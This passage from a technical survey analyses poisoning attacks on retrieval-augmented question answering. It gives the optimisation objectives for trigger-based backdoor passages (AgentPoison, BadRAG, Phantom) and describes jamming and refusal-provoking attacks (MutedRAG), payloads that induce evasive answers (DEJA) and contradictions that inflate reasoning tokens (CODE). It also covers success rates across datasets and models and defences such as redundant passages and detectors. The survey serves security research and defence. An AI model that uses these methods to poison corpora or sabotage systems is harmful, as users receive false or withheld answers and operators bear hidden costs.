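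The explanation is plausible but weakly supported. The comparison covers only three models, and its benchmark score for Mistral comes from a different fine-tuned version than the one attacked. Two other safety benchmarks also rank Llama-2-7B at or near the top, but their order for the remaining models doesn't match the order of vulnerability. A fourth ranks Llama-2-7B below a larger Llama-2 model in some tests. The pattern therefore rests largely on one model from 2023. A firmer conclusion is that these benchmarks don't measure resistance to jamming, so a good score isn't evidence of it.

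### Refusals that wait for a trigger

Trigger-based attacks can't use query inclusion because the attacker doesn't know the questions in advance. RSB includes three such attacks, all of which require the retriever's parameters.

AgentPoison optimises the trigger itself. Its designers built it to attack AI agents that look up past examples, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it to question answering. The attacker looks for a string that, added to any question, moves the question's vector close to that of the poisoned passage, which consists of the same string followed by an instruction to refuse. In simplified form, the aim is

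$$\tau^{*} = \arg\max_{\tau}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\text{sim}\big(q\oplus\tau,\ \tau\oplus I\big)$$

where $Q$ is a set of sample questions and $I$ is the instruction.

In BadRAG and Phantom, the attacker fixes the trigger in advance, for example as a company's name, and optimises only the passage. The passage should score high for questions with the trigger and low for the rest. BadRAG uses a contrastive loss, a quantity that shrinks as one kind of pair becomes more similar than another. With $s(q,p)$ for the retrieval score, $Q_\tau$ for sample questions with the trigger and $Q_0$ for questions without it, the standard form of such a loss is

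$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(p) = -\frac{1}{|Q_\tau|}\sum_{q\in Q_\tau}\log\frac{e^{s(q,p)}}{e^{s(q,p)}+\sum_{q'\in Q_0}e^{s(q',p)}}$$

Phantom uses a difference loss. In its simplest form, this is the average score for questions without the trigger minus the average for questions with it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}(p) = \frac{1}{|Q_0|}\sum_{q'\in Q_0}s(q',p)\;-\;\frac{1}{|Q_\tau|}\sum_{q\in Q_\tau}s(q,p)$$

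The table gives RSB's results for the two attacks. In each cell, the attack success rate comes first and retrieval F1 second.

| Dataset | BadRAG, cosine | BadRAG, dot product | Phantom, cosine | Phantom, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.81 / 0.72 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 1.00 |
| MS MARCO | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.98 |

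Phantom's success rate on Natural Questions was 0.97 when retrieval used the dot product and 0.00 when it used cosine similarity, the default in RSB. The F1 scores show that the whole difference arose in retrieval. With cosine similarity, no poisoned passage reached the model, so the 0.00 is not evidence that the payload is weak. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the attack's limited robustness under cosine similarity.

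The form of the loss suggests a reason. The loss is lower when a passage scores much higher for questions with the trigger than for other questions, but such a passage can still score below the genuine ones. Suppose the average question vector is (0.8, 0.6) with the trigger and (1, 0) without it. The difference loss is lowest when the passage vector points in the direction of the difference, (−0.2, 0.6). The cosine between that direction and the triggered questions' vector is only about 0.32, so a genuine passage with a cosine of 0.7 ranks far above it. With the dot product, the attacker can keep the direction and lengthen the vector. At length 5, the passage scores 1.58 for the triggered questions and −1.58 for the others, while a genuine passage with a vector of length 1 scores 0.7 for the triggered questions.

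With cosine similarity, AgentPoison succeeded on 99% of Natural Questions targets and 100% of targets from HotpotQA, MS MARCO and SQuAD. For BoolQ, RSB's main results list a success rate of 0.00 and an accuracy of 1.00, but its defence results list the reverse for the same undefended system. F1 was 1.00, so the two numbers were probably swapped in the main results.

AgentPoison's F1 was also 1.00 on the other four datasets, so its passages filled the entire top five, making it a flooding attack as well as a trigger-based one. Its near-perfect rates also depend on users typing a string that the attacker computed. Someone asking about a company will name it, but has no reason to add an optimised string. RSB excludes PR-Attack because the attacker has to alter the question, and in practice an attacker using AgentPoison would usually have to do the same. BadRAG and Phantom have lower rates in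 RSB's default setting but represent the more realistic threat.

Zhang and colleagues found that adding triggers to questions often made even the unpoisoned system say it didn't know. They removed these questions before testing, so those refusals don't inflate the results.

### Provoking the model's safety guardrails

MutedRAG, which Suo and colleagues published in April 2025, exploits safety training directly. The attacker inserts a passage containing a dangerous request that models are trained to refuse, along with text that diverts the model from the user's question to that request. The model then refuses to answer, even though the user's question was harmless. In the black-box version, each passage begins with a target question. In the white-box version, the attacker groups similar questions and tunes one passage for each group, using a score that also favours natural wording.

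Suo and colleagues report three measures. The impact rate is the share of target questions for which a poisoned passage reaches the top-k. The inner attack success rate is the share of those affected questions that the system refuses. The ordinary ASR, over all target questions, is the product of the two:

$$\text{ASR} = \text{impact rate}\times\text{inner ASR}$$

Separating the two rates shows where an attack fails. On MS MARCO with GPT-4, the black-box version reached 81% of questions and blocked 30% of those, for an ASR of 25%. The white-box version, which used fewer than half as many passages, reached only 43% of questions but blocked 43% of those, for an ASR of 19%.

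The black-box version's attack success rate across eight models, mostly from 2023, was 65% to 97% on HotpotQA, 25% to 69% on Natural Questions and 25% to 65% on MS MARCO. The newest model, an experimental Gemini from December 2024, refused 91% of questions on HotpotQA, 52% on Natural Questions and 48% on MS MARCO.

Suo and colleagues emphasise that one passage can block several questions. On HotpotQA, 785 tuned passages affected about 4,140 questions, an average of more than five each. On the other two datasets, the ratio was close to one, so the white-box version saved the attacker little effort per affected question there.

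The study's baseline is PoisonedRAG with a refusal as the planted answer. With GPT-4 and a single passage per question, it succeeded on fewer than 4% of questions on every dataset, far below MutedRAG. However, MutedRAG also tells the model to disregard the user's question, and the study has no baseline that only instructs the model to refuse. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, such an instruction jammed 77% to 87% of Natural Questions targets on the two Llama 2 and two smaller Vicuna models. MutedRAG blocked 41% to 69% on the same four models. The studies used different questions and prompts, but the comparison doesn't suggest that triggering guardrails works better than a direct command.

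### Evasive answers

A system can also fail without refusing, by giving fluent responses that stay on topic but don't settle the question. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues described these "soft failures" in April 2026. Their attack, the Deceptive Evolutionary Jamming Attack (DEJA), inserts one document per question. Each document contains the question, a bridging text and a payload that gives the model a reason for caution. The reason may be that authoritative sources supposedly conflict, that records are incomplete, that the question is a matter of interpretation or that the answer depends on the user's circumstances.

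GPT-4.1 mini gives each response an Answer Utility Score from 1 to 5, because counting refusals would miss this kind of damage. A score of at least 4 means the response answers the question well. A score from 2.0 to 3.5 is a soft failure, and a score below 2.0 is a hard failure, such as an open refusal. The study reports both failure rates separately and includes only questions whose answers scored at least 4 before the attack.

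An auxiliary model writes several payloads, tests them on the target system, and then revises and combines the best ones over a few generations. The search favours payloads whose responses score close to a target utility $\tau_{\text{soft}}$ in the soft-failure range. For a response with score $u$, the fitness is

$$F = \frac{1}{D(u)+\epsilon},\qquad D(u) = |u-\tau_{\text{soft}}|\cdot\begin{cases}\lambda & \text{if } u \text{ is above the soft-failure range}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

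Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ is greater than 1, so the search penalises a response more for being too informative than for being too empty.

In one example, the poisoned system still mentioned the correct place, Bass Lake, but surrounded it with invented alternatives and doubts about the archives. The score fell from 5.0 to 2.8. A test that only checks whether the correct answer appears could count this response as correct.

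With GTR as the retriever, the soft-failure rate for Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B was 82% to 92% on Natural Questions, 94% to 98% on FiQA (financial questions) and 80% to 82% on HotpotQA. Open refusals stayed below 15% throughout. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues retrieved one extra passage during attacks, so that they could measure the effect of the inserted document without also removing a genuine one.

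The same model that guided the search also scored the results, which could have inflated them. Two checks suggest that any inflation was small. Four graduate students rated 50 responses per dataset, and the soft-failure rates based on their ratings were within 2.5 percentage points of the automatic ones. With four different judging models, the soft-failure rate on Natural Questions ranged from 81% to 91%.

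DEJA's documents transferred to other models far better than Shafran and colleagues' blockers. Documents written against Llama-2-7B caused soft failures on 67% of Natural Questions targets with GPT-4.1 mini, 71% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. This is probably because they are readable arguments for doubt, which can influence many models, while a search-built blocker is a string of tokens fitted to one model. However, the two attacks' success rates measure different outcomes, since a hedged answer counts as a success for DEJA but not for a blocker.

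The attack was weaker on some newer small models. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues measured soft-failure rates of 53% on Natural Questions and 41% on HotpotQA for Qwen3-4B (2025), compared with 84% and 79% for Llama-3-8B (2024).

### Correct answers at a higher cost

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes time and computing power. *CODE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that makes these steps much longer but leaves the answer intact, so an operator who monitored only answer quality would not notice it.

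The attack targets questions with numerical answers and inserts one passage for each. The passage offers three statements, each with a slightly different number and a plausible reason for it, such as a narrower or broader way of counting. It also states that exactly two of them are true, although its evidence supports only one. No answer fits both that claim and the evidence, so the model keeps rechecking. The attacker then rewrites the passage in different styles and keeps the versions that use the most reasoning tokens. Most of the increase in tokens comes from the contradiction rather than the rewriting.

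Zhang, Jia and colleagues measure success as a multiple of the normal number of reasoning tokens. The token-level multiple divides the average number under attack by the average without it. The task-level multiple works out the ratio for each question and then averages the ratios:

$$\text{task-level multiple} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r_i^{\text{poisoned}}}{r_i^{\text{clean}}}$$

Suppose one question goes from 100 tokens to 2,000 and another from 1,000 to 5,000. The token-level multiple is 7,000/1,100, or about 6.4, while the task-level multiple is the average of 20 and 5, or 12.5. The token-level figure is closer to what an operator would pay, because the task-level figure gives as much weight to questions that originally used few tokens as to those that used many.

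The table shows the results for 200 HotpotQA questions. The retriever returned the inserted passage every time.

| Model | Tokens, clean | Tokens, poisoned | Token-level multiple | Task-level multiple | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 | 7,996 | 21 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 | 10,721 | 7 | 21 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 | 55,665 | 25 | 43 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
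| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 | 9,795 | 10 | 22 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.1 | 447 | 3,376 | 8 | 13 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

On 200 questions from MuSiQue, another multi-hop dataset, the token-level multiple ranged from 5.3 for GPT-5.1 to 21.6 for Qwen-Plus.

Accuracy rose for every model on both datasets, although Zhang, Jia and colleagues describe it as unaffected. It probably rose because one of the three statements in the attack passage contains a reference value for the answer. If that value is correct, the attack supplies information that the genuine passages may lack, but the attacker would need to know the right answer in advance, as CorruptRAG's attacker does. The results therefore don't show that the attack would preserve accuracy if the attacker had to guess the answer.

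## How attack success varies across question-answering datasets

Most of the comparisons so far use Natural Questions. In RSB, Zhang and colleagues ran all 13 attacks on five datasets and kept the rest of the system the same, so the results show how far success depends on the questions and the corpus. Contriever ranks the passages by cosine similarity and passes the top five to GPT-4o-mini, which must answer from them as briefly as possible. Each dataset has 100 filtered target questions for each class of attack.

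Zhang and colleagues averaged five runs of each test and did not report the variance because it was small. Repeating a test evens out randomness in the model's responses, but the 100 questions stay the same. If an attack's true success rate is 62%, a fresh random sample of 100 questions would usually give a rate between 52% and 72%. Gaps of less than about ten points between datasets are therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Comparisons between attacks of the same class on one dataset are more precise because those attacks share their target questions.

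Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate (ASR) followed by retrieval F1. The three refusal attacks come from Shafran and colleagues.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | SQuAD | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0.62 / 0.96 | 0.81 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.93 | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.65 / 0.96 |
| Plain instruction, black-box | 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.89 |
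| CorruptRAG-AS | 0.89 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 0.68 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.84 / 0.78 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.97 |
| Refusal, instruction | 0.85 / 0.75 | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.80 / 0.73 |
| Refusal, auxiliary model | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.56 | 0.99 / 0.90 | 0.71 / 0.85 |
| Refusal, search | 0.59 / 0.76 | 0.69 / 0.80 | 0.35 / 0.48 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.51 / 0.70 |
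| AgentPoison | 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
| BadRAG | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

An instruction to refuse succeeded on every target question from HotpotQA and SQuAD, 80% of those from BoolQ and 68% of those from MS MARCO. The SQuAD and BoolQ corpora share more than 99% of their text, so the 20-point difference in success must come almost entirely from the questions.

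AgentPoison's 0.00 success rate on BoolQ is almost certainly the misprint already described. When RSB tested a filter that removes passages with unusually long vectors, the filter caught none of AgentPoison's passages on BoolQ, and the attack's success rate was 1.00.

### Failures of retrieval and failures of persuasion

The perfect F1 scores in the table show that RSB's attackers insert five passages per question, so multiplying F1 by five gives the average number of poisoned passages in the top five. For the refusal instruction on MS MARCO, that number is 3.1.

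An average of 3.1 could mean about three poisoned passages for every question, or five for some questions and none for others. The vector-length filter's miss rate helps distinguish these cases. The filter flags almost nothing, so its miss rate is about 1 for any question with poisoned passages in the top five, and RSB appears to count it as 0 for a question with none. The average miss rate therefore approximates the share of questions for which at least one poisoned passage reached the model, which the table shows beside the ASR.

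| Attack | Natural Questions, reached | Natural Questions, ASR | MS MARCO, reached | MS MARCO, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Plain instruction, black-box | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Refusal, instruction | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Refusal, auxiliary model | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
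| Refusal, search | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The refusal instruction reached the model for about 71 of the 100 MS MARCO questions and succeeded on 68. Its weaker result on that dataset is therefore due almost entirely to retrieval failures. The same is true of plain instructions and CorruptRAG-AS, which succeeded on nearly every question for which they reached the model.

Question length may be one reason why these passages missed the top five more often on MS MARCO. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) inserted five copies of the query into two smaller datasets, SciFact (scientific claims, with 8.3 usable words per query on average) and NFCorpus (medical topics, with 2.5). They measured the damage with nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents rank nearer the top. With a small dense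 retriever, nDCG fell from 0.713 to 0.269 on SciFact and from 0.345 to 0.137 on NFCorpus. Adding a payload to each copy made almost no difference on SciFact (0.271) but weakened the attack on NFCorpus, where nDCG rose to 0.205. When the question is short, the payload makes up more of the passage and moves its vector further from the question's. Bing searches are often short too, although nobody has tested this explanation on MS MARCO.

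PoisonedRAG's failures on Natural Questions had a different cause. At least one of its passages reached the model for every question, and on average 4.8 of the five retrieved passages were poisoned, but the model gave the false answer only 62% of the time. On SQuAD, retrieval was almost identical, but the success rate was 91%.

Part of that gap may come from how many questions the model can answer from memory. TrustRAG, one of RSB's defences, deletes suspicious passages and has the model also use knowledge from its training. Against PoisonedRAG, it deleted nearly all the poisoned passages, which made up nearly everything the retriever had returned. The remaining accuracy is a rough guide to what GPT-4o-mini can answer from memory: 0.49 on SQuAD, 0.60 on HotpotQA, 0.68 on Natural Questions, 0.77 on MS MARCO and 0.79 on BoolQ. PoisonedRAG did best on SQuAD, where this accuracy was lowest, and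 relatively badly on Natural Questions and BoolQ. MS MARCO doesn't fit the pattern, since the model could answer most questions from memory and the attack still succeeded on 81% of them. The weak auxiliary model that wrote RSB's PoisonedRAG passages also lowers attack success rates, perhaps more on some datasets than on others.

*ToxicRAG* also found that an attack that gets more poisoned passages into the search results is not always more successful. PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG-AS often placed more poisoned passages near the top of the results than ToxicRAG's own attack, but ToxicRAG's had the highest ASR in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model and tied for the highest in the other. Its lead over the next best attack was 5 to 9 points on Natural Questions, 7 to 11 on HotpotQA and 0 to 4 on MS MARCO. These are single runs, so the smaller leads could be due to chance.

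The refusal instruction succeeded on all 100 SQuAD questions, although the passages written for each question reached the model in only about 92 cases. The other eight refusals may have come from passages written for other questions, since RSB puts the poison for all 100 questions into one corpus and many SQuAD questions are vague without their paragraph. Sung and colleagues measured this kind of spillover on NFCorpus. With latent semantic analysis, an older way of turning texts into vectors, the top ten results included poison written for the query itself for 80.5% of queries, and poison written for any query for 96.6%. However, poisoned documents made up 31% of their corpus, compared with about 0.01% of RSB's.

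### The expanded datasets

Zhang and colleagues also built two enlarged versions of each dataset, EX-M and EX-L, with the same target questions as the original. For EX-M, GPT-4o-mini wrote five passages supporting the correct answer to each target question, and the researchers put the question at the start of each passage. EX-L has 30 such passages per question. On Natural Questions, EX-M adds 500 passages and EX-L adds 3,000, or about 0.02% and 0.11% of the corpus.

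The next table shows results for four attacks on the three versions of Natural Questions. Each cell lists the values for the original, EX-M and EX-L, in that order.

| Attack | ASR | Retrieval F1 | Poisoned places out of five | Share of questions reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0.62, 0.11, 0.03 | 0.96, 0.48, 0.19 | 4.80, 2.40, 0.95 | 1.00, 0.96, 0.57 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 0.88, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.95, 0.40, 0.17 | 4.75, 2.00, 0.85 | 1.00, 0.71, 0.30 |
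| Plain instruction, black-box | 0.94, 0.16, 0.08 | 0.91, 0.20, 0.08 | 4.55, 1.00, 0.40 | 0.94, 0.35, 0.09 |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 0.89, 0.14, 0.00 | 0.86, 0.07, 0.00 | 4.30, 0.35, 0.00 | 0.90, 0.18, 0.00 |

On EX-M, PoisonedRAG's passages still reached the model for 96% of the questions, but they made up about half of the five passages in the prompt instead of nearly all of them. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to 11%. When the prompt also contained two or three correct passages, the model usually based its answer on those.

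CorruptRAG-AK held up much better than PoisonedRAG because its passages, which dispute the correct answer, remained persuasive even beside passages that supported that answer. Dividing ASR by the share of questions for which at least one poisoned passage was retrieved gives CorruptRAG-AK a success rate of 88% on the original dataset, 70% on EX-M and 67% on EX-L, compared with 62%, 11% and 5% for PoisonedRAG. The extra correct passages reduced CorruptRAG-AK's success mainly by keeping its poisoned passages out of the top five.

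The two attacks also spread their passages differently across questions, despite similar F1 scores. When at least one CorruptRAG-AK passage was retrieved for a question, the attack took 2.8 of the five places on average, in both EX-M and EX-L. By the same measure, PoisonedRAG took 2.5 in EX-M and 1.7 in EX-L. CorruptRAG-AK therefore held a majority of the places more often, which explains some of its advantage on EX-L but little of it on EX-M.

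The drop appears on every dataset, though its size varies:

| Attack and version | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | SQuAD | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, EX-M | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| PoisonedRAG, EX-L | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| CorruptRAG-AK, EX-M | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| CorruptRAG-AK, EX-L | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

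PoisonedRAG's success rate of 0.35 on BoolQ may be unreliable. The vector-length filter flagged almost none of its passages on that dataset, so the test with the filter effectively repeated the undefended test, yet it gave 0.19. On the original versions of the other four datasets, PoisonedRAG's success rates with and without the filter agree within 0.03.

Refusal attacks almost stopped working on the expanded datasets. Passages containing the refusal instruction succeeded on at most 3% of questions in any of these datasets, because they almost never ranked in the top five. Refusal passages generated by an auxiliary model were easier to retrieve but seldom made the system refuse. On HotpotQA's EX-M version, they filled two of the top five places on average and reached the model for 80% of questions, but the system refused to answer only 10%.

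### Whether redundancy protects

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding varied, redundant passages with correct answers is a simple and effective layer of defence. Their experiment supports this only for passages that begin with the target question, because every passage they added did. The poisoned passages get retrieved using the same technique, but ordinary passages about a topic don't begin with the exact words of a future question.

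A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the retriever can't tell PoisonedRAG's passages from the added correct ones, and fills the top five by drawing at random from both. EX-M has five of each, and EX-L has five poisoned passages and 30 correct ones, so the expected numbers of poisoned places are

$$5\times\frac{5}{5+5}=2.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 5\times\frac{5}{5+30}\approx 0.71$$

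On Natural Questions, the actual numbers were 2.40 and 0.95. The random draw also predicts that at least one poisoned passage would reach the model for 56% of questions on EX-L:

$$1-\binom{30}{5}\Big/\binom{35}{5}\approx 0.56$$

The measured share was 57%. Retrieval on the expanded datasets therefore works much like a random draw from two sets of passages built in the same way, and the defender gains by having more passages in the draw. An attacker could also add more. With 30 poisoned passages per question on EX-L, the same calculation puts the poisoned passages back at 2.5 places.

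An operator would also have to know which questions to protect. Writing 30 passages for each of the 91,535 questions in Natural Questions would produce about 2.7 million passages, more than the corpus itself contains, and would still not cover questions worded differently. The method is more practical for a short list of important questions, such as those on a company's help page, where a heading may already repeat the question. For that use, RSB's results are encouraging against every attack except CorruptRAG-AK.

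Sung and colleagues' results suggest that natural redundancy, meaning many genuine documents on the same topic, keeps little of the poison out of the retrieved results. NFCorpus queries tend to have many relevant documents, while SciFact queries usually have one. With five poisoned documents per query and BM25 as the retriever, the poison took 5.0 of the top ten places on SciFact and 4.3 on NFCorpus. NFCorpus's shorter queries may explain part of even this small reduction. By contrast, RSB's question-bearing passages halved PoisonedRAG's share. Sung and colleagues measured only retrieval, so the extra genuine documents might still help a model reject the false answer.

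Even passages that contained the question gave uneven protection. On the EX-L version of MS MARCO, correct passages outnumbered CorruptRAG-AK's poisoned ones six to one, so a random draw of five would have included 0.71 poisoned passages on average. CorruptRAG-AK instead took 2.4 of the five places (an F1 of 0.48), and its attack success rate (ASR) was still 44%.

In RSB's results, only CorruptRAG-AK keeps a high success rate on the expanded datasets. RSB credits CorruptRAG-AS with this in its introduction but CorruptRAG-AK in its later discussion of the results, so the introduction probably names the wrong version. CorruptRAG-AS succeeded on 5% to 18% of questions on the EX-M versions and at most 3% on EX-L. It is weak because its text is rarely retrieved. On Natural Questions EX-M, its text was retrieved for only 18% of questions but the attack succeeded on 14%, so the text was at least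 as persuasive as CorruptRAG-AK's when the model saw it. When retrieval used the dot product instead of cosine similarity, its success rate on the same dataset rose to 46%.

### Retrieving more passages

Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks on the original Natural Questions stayed effective at every k they tried, even though a larger k can bring in more unpoisoned passages. If an attacker inserts five passages and the system retrieves 20, at least 15 are not the attacker's. But for most of these questions, only one passage in the unpoisoned top five supports the correct answer, so retrieving more adds mainly irrelevant text. The poisoned passages remain the majority of those that offer any answer.

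On the expanded datasets, a larger k brought in more poisoned passages without making most attacks more successful. The random-draw model can explain this. On EX-L, doubling k from 5 to 10 doubles the expected number of poisoned passages from 0.71 to 1.43, but it also doubles the expected number of correct ones, so the expected share of poisoned passages stays at one in seven. An attack like PoisonedRAG, which does badly when correct passages are present, therefore gains nothing from the larger k.

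The two CorruptRAG attacks did become more successful on EX-M as k increased. One retrieved passage that calls the correct answer outdated can be enough, so success depends mostly on whether at least one is retrieved, which is more likely with a larger k. In the random-draw model for EX-L, the chance rises from 56% at k = 5 to 84% at k = 10.

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, measured the effect of each additional false passage more directly, by editing passages after retrieval. The experiment tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, on evidence from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. The paper's "fooled rate" was 0.4% with no corrupted passages, although the model adopted no falsehood in that test. The rate was 35.7% with one corrupted passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three, so the first raised it most. However, the claims tested at each level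 may differ in kind, because some passages were hard to corrupt. When Fasolino tried to change numbers in three passages, all three changed in only 6% of cases.

More recent attacks are designed for prompts that also contain correct passages. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats the number of passages retrieved and the number inserted as separate limits. Most of its poisoned passages support the false answer in different styles, and one casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer without naming that answer. The paper also scores success more strictly than RSB, counting a response that contains both answers as a failed attack.

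### Subject matter and question length

RSB's datasets differ much more in their questions than in their subject matter. None of its corpora resembles the technical documentation that a company's internal assistant might search.

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) compares a technical corpus of 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security, with a general corpus of 96,561 Wikipedia articles from FEVER. Each attack inserts two documents, one that carries harmful security advice and another that links it to ordinary topics. Thornton tuned both documents with a gradient-guided search and counted an attack as successful only if both appeared in the results for the target query and stayed out of the results for at least 70% of harmless queries. The paper calls the second condition stealth.

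| Corpus | Both documents retrieved | Stealth | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Stack Exchange | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| FEVER | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Although the attacks on FEVER had a 0% success rate, the retriever returned both poisoned documents every time. The attacks failed only because the same documents also appeared for harmless queries. A further 25 attacks on a sample of 2,000 FEVER documents gave the same result. Thornton concludes that the corpus itself is the defence, but that holds only against an attacker who needs to stay hidden. An attacker who just wants the false advice to reach users would do better on FEVER than on Security Stack Exchange.

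Thornton attributes the difference to vocabulary, since security terms stand out in an encyclopedia but blend in on a security site. A lack of competing documents would have the same effect, because in a corpus with few documents about security, a poisoned one may be the best match for almost any security question. The results fit this second explanation, as poisoned documents appeared for 50% to 70% of harmless queries on the full FEVER corpus and for 92% to 100% on the much smaller sample.

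The comparison is also small. Each group of nine covers three attack scenarios, with three trials each, and on Security Stack Exchange the results varied as much between scenarios as between the two corpora. The retriever returned both documents in every trial for one scenario and in none for another. In a larger test on Security Stack Exchange, with 50 attacks and only the top five results, the retriever returned both documents in 38% of cases, and 6% of the attacks met both conditions.

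Poisoned documents were also harder to detect in the technical corpus. Thornton scored each detector with F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of poisoned documents found. A detector that looks for rare words scored 0.400 on FEVER but 0.010 on Security Stack Exchange, where words such as "bypass" and "injection" are normal. The best detector, which compares how often a document appears for sensitive and for harmless queries, scored 0.632 on FEVER and 0.171 on Security Stack Exchange. At a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, it found 66.7% of the poisoned documents on FEVER but only 16.7% on Security Stack Exchange. A detector that works on Wikipedia text, such as FEVER's, may therefore miss most of the poisoned documents in a technical collection.

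The length of users' questions affects how much an attacker must know. RSB's targeted and refusal attacks assume the attacker knows the exact question. Sung and colleagues gave the attacker only a few randomly chosen words from it. Their retriever combined keyword matching with a simple measure of meaning. On 162 long SciFact queries, two words were about 20% of the usable words, and at least one of five poisoned documents reached the top ten for 39.5% of queries. With four words, about 40%, this rose to 89.5%. On NFCorpus, two words covered the whole query in 57.6% of cases, so an attacker who could guess the topic would often have guessed the question too.

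## How the language model and the system design change attack success

The comparison across datasets used one answering model, GPT-4o-mini, in a system that searches once per question. Using a different model or search process can change an attack's success as much as using a different dataset.

### Ten language models in spring 2025

Zhang and colleagues ran RSB's attacks on Natural Questions with ten models available in spring 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Scout. All ten were substantially vulnerable, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much more resistant than the rest, especially to targeted poisoning. This suggests that developers can make a model better at ignoring harmful text in its sources.

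That resistance didn't extend to every kind of system. When the system retrieved pairs of images and text, a plain instruction succeeded on 89% of questions with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 45% with GPT-4.1. In agents that look up past examples, AgentPoison succeeded on only 4% of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 83% with GPT-4o. An adapted version of CorruptRAG-AK succeeded on 66% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 51% with GPT-4o.

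### Tests on 2026 models

Newer models are still vulnerable. Thornton ran 15 attack scenarios on each of five models and reported success rates of 46.7% for GPT-5.3, 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% for Llama 4. The gap between GPT-5.3 and Claude is only two scenarios, and GPT-5.3 did barely better than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. A successful attack didn't always lead to harmful output. Thornton recorded a safety violation in one scenario for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 14 for Llama 4.

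*Vis-Poison* (2026) plants misleading images in systems that retrieve images. The attack's success rate ranged from 40% to 63% across settings, but within each setting the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 4 Maverick differed by less than two percentage points. These rates also depend on whether the system retrieves the planted image, which may partly explain why they are similar.

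In August 2026, Zhurekbay and colleagues ran a larger comparison of five single-passage attacks on eight models. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, averaged over Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO.

| Model | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain | Plain instruction | CorruptRAG-AK | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67 | 85 | 49 | 77 | 90 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 53 | 79 | 87 | 72 | 86 |
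| GPT-4o-mini | 51 | 73 | 87 | 80 | 85 |
| GPT-5-mini | 47 | 60 | 88 | 77 | 74 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 52 | 45 | 46 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54 | 63 | 94 | 84 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 38 | 55 | 79 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43 | 44 | 37 | 52 | 52 |

The most effective payload depends on the model. It was DenialRAG against Mistral-7B, a plain instruction against GPT-5.2 and CorruptRAG-AK against GPT-5.5. CorruptRAG-AK succeeded on 79% of questions against GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 was the most resistant of the eight models to DenialRAG.

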